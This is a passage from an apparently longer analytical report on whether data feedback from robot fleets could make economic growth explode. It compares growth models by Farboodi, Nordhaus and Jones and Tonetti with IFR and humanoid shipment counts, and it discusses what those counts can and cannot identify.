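The exponent 1+η is above 1 for any positive η, so D reaches infinity at a finite date. More data make machines better at producing machines, and the additional machines produce more data.

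The time left before the blow-up is about 1/(η·g), where g is the current growth rate of capital. For η = 0.2 and capital that doubles every year, that is 7.2 years, compared with 8.7 in the simpler model of fleet and data. The time is shorter because data now depend on output, so a robot that does twice as much work records twice as much data.

The result also holds when households choose their savings rate instead of saving at an arbitrary fixed rate. Near the blow-up, the rate they choose approaches 1/((1+η)·θ), where θ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. With η = 0.2 and θ = 3, this is about 28%.

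Growth does not accelerate from the beginning, however. In the symmetric economy, the production exponent α equals γ, the share of tasks that machines do. If wear is negligible and capital has settled into a constant proportion to data, the growth rate falls until γ reaches 1/(1+η) and rises after that. This turning point is at 83% of tasks if η is 0.2 and at 91% if η is 0.1, so growth could slow for a long time before it explodes.

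### How well the assumptions hold

The most doubtful assumption is that productivity rises without limit as data accumulate. As in the model of fleet and data, a ceiling on productivity makes growth eventually exponential rather than explosive. Automation can still become complete, because machines keep getting more plentiful relative to workers. Farboodi and colleagues defend their assumption with a similar point, which is a good defence of complete automation but not of explosive growth.

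Prediction error (the loss) falls as a power of data, and they get the power law by assuming that productivity is one divided by that error, perhaps raised to some power. They themselves call this assumption "substantial", and it looks weak for robots. In Cowling's tests, the model with the lowest prediction error almost never picked up the ball. Even if error means failed attempts, the inverse is a fair approximation of productivity only while failures take up most of a robot's day.

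The model also assumes that *people's work supplies as much data* per unit of output as machines' work does. But a person stacking shelves normally records nothing. If such work added no data and no data carried over between tasks, machines would never learn the tasks that people still do. Companies can pay people to film themselves, as Figure does, and the paper treats the shortage as a "cold start" that paid labelling and workplace recording will probably overcome. In a variant where machines cannot do a task at all until they have enough data, a task twice as difficult needs 2^(1/η) times as much data, or 32 times as much if η is 0.2.

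*Free sharing* mainly affects the date of the blow-up, unless the number of companies grows in proportion to the economy.

*If data never go out of date*, the explosion starts from any beginning, however small. If a share ω of data expires each year, people's work alone can sustain a data stock of only L/ω. With η = 0.2 and a constant savings rate, an economy that starts with almost no data or machines gets stuck if this stock is less than about 7% of the amount of data at which machines can just replace themselves. Once an economy has escaped this trap, expiry no longer prevents the explosion.

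The explosion result also assumes symmetric tasks. Farboodi and colleagues call this assumption largely cosmetic, which seems right as long as data help at least a little with every task. But the assumption fits the present economy badly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in US private business in 2023 and that capital received 42% of the income. In a symmetric economy, these two shares would be equal. New tasks also complicate the result, because people keep an advantage in each one until enough data on it have accumulated or spilled over from similar tasks.

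The model has no lags. Any fixed minimum delay between work and its effect on later output would keep output finite at every date. The model also has no fixed resources. If land or ore limits production so that output is D^η·K^α, the blow-up requires α + η > 1, the same threshold as for robots that build robots when φ is 1.

### Nordhaus and the supply-side singularity

Economic models can also produce explosive growth without including data. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether rapid progress in computing could make the whole economy accelerate. The answer depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and natural resources. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, producers shift towards the input that is improving fastest and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, Nordhaus concludes that better computers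 eventually become irrelevant to growth.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation of the supply-side case. Labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates although the rate of innovation is constant. With a constant savings rate, capital's growth rate eventually rises by about 10% a year but is finite at every date, so growth is super-exponential without a finite-time blow-up. In the data model, productivity responds to output, so productivity growth accelerates too.

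The data model also works when tasks are complements, a case in which Nordhaus expects no singularity. It works because the boundary between human and automated tasks moves. At any fixed boundary, people and machines complement each other, but machines fully replace people in each task that becomes automated.

Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether a singularity is approaching, and four of them indicated that it is not. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the verdict as "not before 2100". The tests used data from before the current AI boom, so they are weak evidence about the next decade. Nordhaus counted a rising capital share as one sign of an approaching singularity, and in the figures Jones and Tonetti use, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. But the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% over roughly the same period,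 as one would expect if computing and other inputs are complements.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas make machines more productive, and the economy spends part of its output to find them. As in the data model, machines take over a task when they become cheaper than people. Tasks are strong complements, with σ = 0.3, and ideas become harder to find as they accumulate.

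Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need people. Suppose 5% do, and machines become infinitely productive at all the others. Starting from an economy in which people did everything, output rises only 3.6-fold if workers stay in their current tasks, or 72-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task, growth eventually explodes. Growth explodes in the data model partly because the model assumes that machines can do every task, with f_i above zero for each one.

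Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for several decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Both are physical jobs, so the forecast depends partly on how capable robots become. Professional sport is another example, but people might go on playing it however good robots became, because spectators want to watch people.

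In an intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if a measure of increasing returns, Φ, is above 1. Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model in two ways:

| Machines improve as fast as in | Φ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US private business since 1950 | 0.95 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075, eventually about 19% |
| The computer industry since 1987 | 2.06 | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |

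The value of 0.95 for Φ is fragile because it depends on how fast automation has spread, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge how far machines had taken them over. Under their approximate formula, halving that rate would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth from 19% a year to about 1.3%.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the computer calibration is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the expectation that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for. Past automation rates cannot settle this disagreement, because machines have never before been able to learn a new task from recordings of people doing it.

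## Robot counts and their use in calibrating growth models

Calibrating a growth model means choosing its parameters so that it matches measured data. The longest record of robot numbers comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association whose figures for some countries go back to 1993. These figures measure how many robots factories have bought, which may be only weakly related to how fast robots could multiply.

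### What the IFR counts

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an automatic machine that moves along at least three axes and that people can reprogram and adapt to a different job. Nearly all suppliers report their numbers, directly or through national associations.

A self-driving cart that carries parts around a factory counts as a service robot. If the cart has an arm, the arm is counted in the industrial statistics and the cart in the service statistics. An arm that a person steers by remote control is not a robot under the international standard that the IFR follows, so the counts may miss many of the machines that companies use to record training data.

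Service robot counts are smaller but growing faster. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to IFR (2026). About 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics.

### Stock, installations and production

*Installations* are the robots newly put to work in a year. Many suppliers know only when a robot left their warehouse, so the IFR accepts shipment counts instead. A robot shipped in December may therefore be counted in the year before it starts work. *Production* is the number of robots made, which the IFR gives only for selected countries. The *operational stock* is the number of robots in use, which corresponds to the fleet R in the growth models.

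Nobody observes the stock of working robots directly. The IFR estimates it by adding up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that every robot is retired after exactly 12 years. The exception is Japan, where the national association supplies its own figure. Müller cites a study from 2000 which suggested that the lifetime might be closer to 15 years, but expects cheap modern robots to last less than five.

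IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September, gives the latest figures. The 2024 robot stock figure comes from IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2029, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | 542,000 | over 600,000 | 655,000 | 806,000 |
| Stock at year-end | 4.66 million | 5 million | – | – |

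The stock grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate it doubles in ln 2/ln 1.09 = 8.0 years.

These figures also imply how many robots were retired. An increase of 9% on 4.66 million is about 420,000 robots (the "5 million" is rounded down from nearly 5.1 million). Factories installed about 600,000, so about 180,000 must have left the stock, or 4% of it. A modeller who assumed that a 12-year life means a twelfth of the fleet wears out each year would use 8%, twice as high. Retirements are low because the robots now reaching the age of 12 were installed in 2013, when the industry was much smaller. The 180,000 figure depends on the assumed 12-year life, since no one counted the scrapped robots.

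Other service lives give quite different stocks when applied to the IFR's installation figures:

| Assumed service life | Stock, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.7 million | 9% | 8 years |
| 8 years | 3.9 million | 6% | 13 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 million | 8% | 9 years |
| 12 years | 5.1 million | 9% | 8 years |

The growth rate is lowest if robots are assumed to last eight years, because those from 2017, a boom year, would then have dropped out of the count in 2025. Someone looking for a feedback loop in the growth rate could easily mistake the effect of an old boom for one.

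The stock also responds slowly to changes in demand. Installations rose by only about 10% in total between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, they would take more than 20 years to double. The stock kept growing much faster because factories were still installing about three times as many robots as they retired. If installations stayed at 600,000 a year, the stock would level off at 7.2 million after 12 years.

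IFR's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 implies that installations will grow by about 7% a year from 2026. Subtracting the robots that turn 12 each year gives a stock of about 6.8 million at the end of 2029, growing by about 6% a year. Fleet growth therefore slows even under the industry's own optimistic forecast.

All of the increase in 2025 came from China, where installations rose by 20% to 354,000. Installations in the rest of the world stayed at about 247,000, with a 12% rise in the United States and falls of 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Local demand is a more likely explanation for these differences than how good robots are at building robots, since a factory in Germany can buy much the same robots as one in China.

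### Output by type of robot

Epoch AI's report on scaling up robot production covers a much wider range of machines than the IFR's industrial statistics. Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 and the doubling time of its trend since 2022:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
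| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

A total for all robots would mainly reflect the number of vacuum cleaners, which make up most wheeled robots. The doubling time for robot arms is also uncertain, because the IFR's figures show installations growing less than half as fast over the same period. Denain and Rivière published their estimate in April, before the IFR's count for 2025 came out, and the two may cover somewhat different machines.

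Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the growth trend for humanoids. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers buy these for inspection and security work. In their scenario for a surge in demand, they assume the doubling time for humanoids will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027.

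If all the trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 593 million wheeled robots in 2031. These must be cumulative production totals, because yearly output of wheeled robots would reach only about 110 million by then. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid projection much more speculative than the others. Humanoid output would have to double about 12 more times to reach it.

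### The newest humanoid counts

Several firms track humanoids, and they disagree:

| Count by | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in the first half of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 | nearly 300% |
| IDC | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | 272% |
| A Chinese industry alliance | – | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – |

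Omdia's figure comes from Fortune (2026). Counterpoint's figure for 2025 comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. IDC's half-year count is in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The alliance's claim is in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), which acknowledges that nobody knows the exact number.

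The counts may differ partly because they define "humanoid" differently. Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, which makes two-armed robots on wheels. Companies' own figures are also hard to compare with outside counts because they often refer to production rather than shipments. Global Times reports that AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September, while the outside counts put its shipments at over 5,000 in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026. The remainder could be third-quarter sales, sales before 2025 or robots still in a warehouse.

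The firms' growth rates agree more closely than their counts. The three firms that compare the half-year with the same months of 2025 report growth equivalent to a doubling time of 5 to 6.3 months. Combining one firm's 2025 count with another's 2026 count could give anything from 4 to 8 months, so it is safer to use a single firm's series.

Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report from 4 December, extends Counterpoint's series to September. It puts global humanoid shipments at over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 for the year so far. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so output has recently been doubling about every eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, since sales may be seasonal, but Denain and Rivière expected a slowdown like this.

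Forecasts of humanoid shipments go out of date quickly. In August, Counterpoint Research projected over 50,000 shipments for 2026. Makers now need to ship only 12,000 in the last quarter to reach 50,000, fewer than they shipped in the third. IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000 shipments by 2030. From IDC's count for 2025, shipments would have to double about once a year, half as fast as the recent trend.

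### The fleet that learns

The right number for the data loop is the size of the *learning fleet*, the robots whose experience reaches a shared training set. The totals of five million industrial robots and 54,000 humanoids (Counterpoint's figure since the start of 2025) do not measure it, and none of these firms counts it.

Most industrial robots surely don't belong to the learning fleet, the robots that send back useful data. A welding arm repeats a programmed movement, so nothing is learned from its millionth weld. Even if every humanoid shipped since the start of 2025 sent back data, they would equal only about 1% of the industrial stock. The share of humanoids that actually send back data is unknown. Counterpoint groups robots for data production together with those for entertainment, and a robot that dances in a shopping centre may record nothing useful. But Counterpoint also describes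 shops such as unmanned pharmacies as important places for gathering data, so some robots with paying customers belong to the learning fleet too.

Even a small learning fleet could record a lot of data. If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 20 million raw hours of data, forty times the half-million hours used to train GEN-1, Generalist AI's model from April. The fleet would match that dataset in just over a week, after 50 hours of work per robot.

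These numbers sound more impressive than they are, mainly because of repetition. Suppose that each robot stays at its own site and that any two hours there have a correlation of 0.05, the value used earlier for effective data. The 20 million hours are then worth only about 200,000. The difference in capability is large if we treat GEN-1's hours as fully varied, add the fleet's data to them and use η = 0.2:

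| Value of the fleet's 20 million hours | Total data, compared with GEN-1's | Useful output per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 41 times | 2.1 times |
| 200,000 | 1.4 times | 1.07 times |

A year's work by 10,000 robots would either double their productivity or raise it by 7%, depending on how much repetition is assumed. No one has measured repetition in a working fleet.

Raw hours are misleading in other ways too. They include time that a robot spends waiting or charging, and recordings that nobody uploads. They also don't account for the data that others collect. At the rate Figure reported in November, its video platform takes in about 43 million hours a year, over twice as much as the 10,000 robots would record.

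### Two dates from one formula

The self-reproducing model is easy to calibrate with the available data and then gives a precise blow-up date. For α = φ = 1 and no wear, the time to blow-up is (1+η)/(η·g), where g is the fleet's growth rate, or 6/g when η = 0.2.

- The stock of industrial robots grows by 9% a year, so g = ln 1.09 = 0.086, and the fleet reaches infinity in about 70 years.
- Humanoid output doubles every six months, so g = ln 2/0.5 = 1.39, and the fleet reaches infinity in about 4 years.

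The first date falls in the 2090s and the second around 2030. Both come from the same formula and the same η, and both use respectable data. Other values of η widen the range further:

| η | Industrial robots, 9% a year | Quadrupeds, doubling in 10 months | Humanoids, doubling in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 590 years | 61 years | 37 years |
| 0.1 | 128 years | 13 years | 7.9 years |
| 0.2 | 70 years | 7.2 years | 4.3 years |
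| 0.5 | 35 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |

These numbers are not forecasts, because g in the formula is the rate at which robots build more robots, while the measured rates come from demand-led production and show how fast people have been ordering robots. If factories in China bought twice as many robots next year, the calculated blow-up would move from about 70 years away to about 40, even though robots would be no better at making robots.

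The estimate of 4.3 years for humanoids has two further problems. If their doubling time is now eight months, as third-quarter data suggest, the estimate rises to about 6 years. The formula also requires the fleet's growth rate, which on an accelerating path is slightly lower than the growth rate of output. Correcting for this alone raises the estimate from 4.3 years to about 5.

"Doubling time" is ambiguous when growth accelerates. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings for AI software in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, and the same distinctions are needed for robots. Suppose a self-reproducing fleet with η = 0.2 has a doubling time of one year. The blow-up is 8.2 years away if the last doubling took one year, 8.7 years away if the figure describes the current growth rate, and 9.2 years away if the next doubling will take one year. Published doubling times are usually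 averages over several past years, so they don't exactly match any of these definitions.

We can already check one of the model's predictions. Steady doubling every six months from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 would give 64,000 in 2026, and an accelerating loop would give more. If makers ship as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000. A data loop may still be adding to growth, but it is too weak so far to offset whatever is slowing growth.

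### What the counts can identify

A set of data *identifies* a parameter if only one value of the parameter fits the data. Yearly robot counts identify the current growth rate reasonably well, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what causes it.

Robot counts are a poor guide to the number of robots that each robot builds per year (s·A in the fleet equation). In 2025 factories installed about 0.13 robots for every robot in use at the start of the year. If robots had built all of them, eight robots would have taken a whole year to make one, which is implausibly slow. The ratio measures demand, so it falls when a robot factory stands idle for lack of orders, just as it does when the factory's robots are slow.

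In principle, a change in the growth rate could identify η. If η is 0.2, the formula puts the blow-up 6/g years from now, and this remaining time must fall by one year every year. So 1/g must fall by one-sixth of a year each year, which for industrial robots would raise growth from 9% to about 9.14% after the first year. Growth actually averaged 11% a year between 2019 and 2024 and was 9% in 2025. Fitting the model to these figures would give a negative η, which would mean that robots get worse with more data. The sensible conclusion is that demand changed for other reasons and hid any effect of learning.

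Even perfect counts would fit several explanations of a fleet's growth. If robots build robots, φ is 1 and nothing wears out, a fleet with α = 1 and η = 0.1 eventually grows along exactly the same curve as one with α = 0.9 and η = 0.21. But once capability reaches a ceiling, the first fleet keeps growing exponentially, while the growth of the second slows to a power of time. A forecaster with only the fleet's history could not tell which to expect.

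The IFR's figures suggest that α in today's factories is probably well below 1. South Korea has the highest robot density, with 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and the world average is 152. Manufacturers therefore employ at least nine people for every robot, so labour is far from being a free input. The value of α cannot be calculated from density, however, because density does not measure how much of the work each robot does.

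Comparing companies would also fail to show whether larger fleets make robots better. The makers with the largest fleets may well have the best robots, but good robots sell well, so a company could have a large fleet even if it learned nothing from it. Estimates of the demand exponent ε have the same problem. Humanoids became cheaper, more capable and more fashionable at the same time, so the sales figures do not show how much each change affected demand.

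Researchers can choose what to vary in an experiment. Tests with different amounts of data give the error exponent β, and tests with different numbers of robots give the product φβ. A robot company could also train its model twice, once with its fleet's recordings and once without. The difference in useful output would measure what the recordings contribute, which cannot be determined from robot counts.

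### How early acceleration would show

Li and colleagues calculate how long a well-informed observer would need to notice that a genuine feedback loop had started, if nothing else disturbed growth. They model software that improves itself, with improvements arriving at random times. Under steady growth, improvements of equal size arrive at a constant average rate. Under accelerating growth, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

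The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if there is any. The observer must then decide between the two cases with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In Li and colleagues' example, capability starts out doubling about every 4.5 months, and each doubling makes improvements arrive 31% faster:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected wait until the decision | Expected time then left before blow-up |
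|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer can get the answer with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but almost too late to use it if progress comes in a few big jumps. The jump in reliability from GEN-0 to GEN-1 suggests that robot software may be closer to the second case.

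When each improvement speeds up the next only slightly, it raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount ℓ. After n improvements, the log rate has risen by n·ℓ. The evidence for acceleration is the sum of the squares of all these rises, which is about ℓ²·n³/3. The observer can decide whether there is acceleration once this sum passes a fixed level, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), and is about 3.2·ℓ^(−2/3) for a 5% error rate. Acceleration that is eight times weaker therefore takes four times as many improvements to detect.

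Real observers have a harder task. If they don't know the starting rate, Li and colleagues think they would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though this is not yet proved. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a weak enough acceleration would still look like steady growth. The calculation also assumes that the record begins when the loop does and that the observer tests only once. Repeating the test after every improvement would produce more false alarms.

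Similar arithmetic gives a rough answer for yearly robot counts. The industrial stock, growing at 9% a year with η = 0.2, would blow up in 70 years. If economic fluctuations typically move each year's growth by two percentage points, an observer who knew η but not the underlying growth rate would need about 24 years of counts to detect the acceleration with the same 5% error. By then the stock would be growing by 14% a year. In practice detection would probably take longer, because booms and slumps last for several years and can mimic or hide acceleration.

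The acceleration would show sooner in a faster-growing fleet. But humanoid makers are also leaving the stage at which a few large orders can double the market, which slows growth just when a feedback loop might be speeding it up.

Li and colleagues also show that when the strength of the feedback is uncertain and could be close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if a blow-up is certain to come eventually. The same is true of the robot formula, because the time to blow-up is roughly 1/(η·g) when η is small. If η is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.4, and the humanoid growth rate is taken at face value, the median time is 4.3 years, there is a one-in-ten chance that it exceeds 19 years, and the mean is infinite. Forecasters should therefore report a median and a range rather than a mean.

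### Measurements for a usable calibration

A calibration that could support a forecast would need at least these measurements:

| Quantity in the model | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Learning fleet, R | Robots whose recordings reached a training set during the year |
| Effective data, D, and φ | Uploaded hours by site and task, discounted for repetition, and how they change as the fleet grows |
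| Data from outside the fleet | Hours of human video, remote control and simulation used in the same training |
| Data returns exponent, η | Useful output per robot after training the same model on different amounts of data |
| Production exponent, α, and speed of building, s | Change in a robot factory's output when it gets more robots and no more staff, with orders to spare |
| Wear, δ | The age at which owners actually scrap robots |
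| Demand exponent, ε | Orders from similar buyers offered robots of different ability at the same price |
| Time lags | Months from an order to a working robot, and from a recording to improved software |

The production row matters most for a blow-up, and the measurement has to cover suppliers as well as the factory. If a factory doubled its robots but gearbox supply still limited its output, α for the whole chain would be close to zero even though the assembly line had plenty of capacity.

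The IFR has started to survey humanoid makers separately and invited all suppliers to take part this year (IFR, 2026). If most of them do, the survey should reduce the disagreement over shipments, but it is unlikely to reveal much about individual learning fleets. In its industrial statistics, the IFR withholds any figure based on fewer than four companies, as Müller explains, and two companies make about three-quarters of the world's humanoids. The robot makers could supply most of the numbers in the table from their own records, but publishing them would also let competitors judge how much the makers' data are worth.
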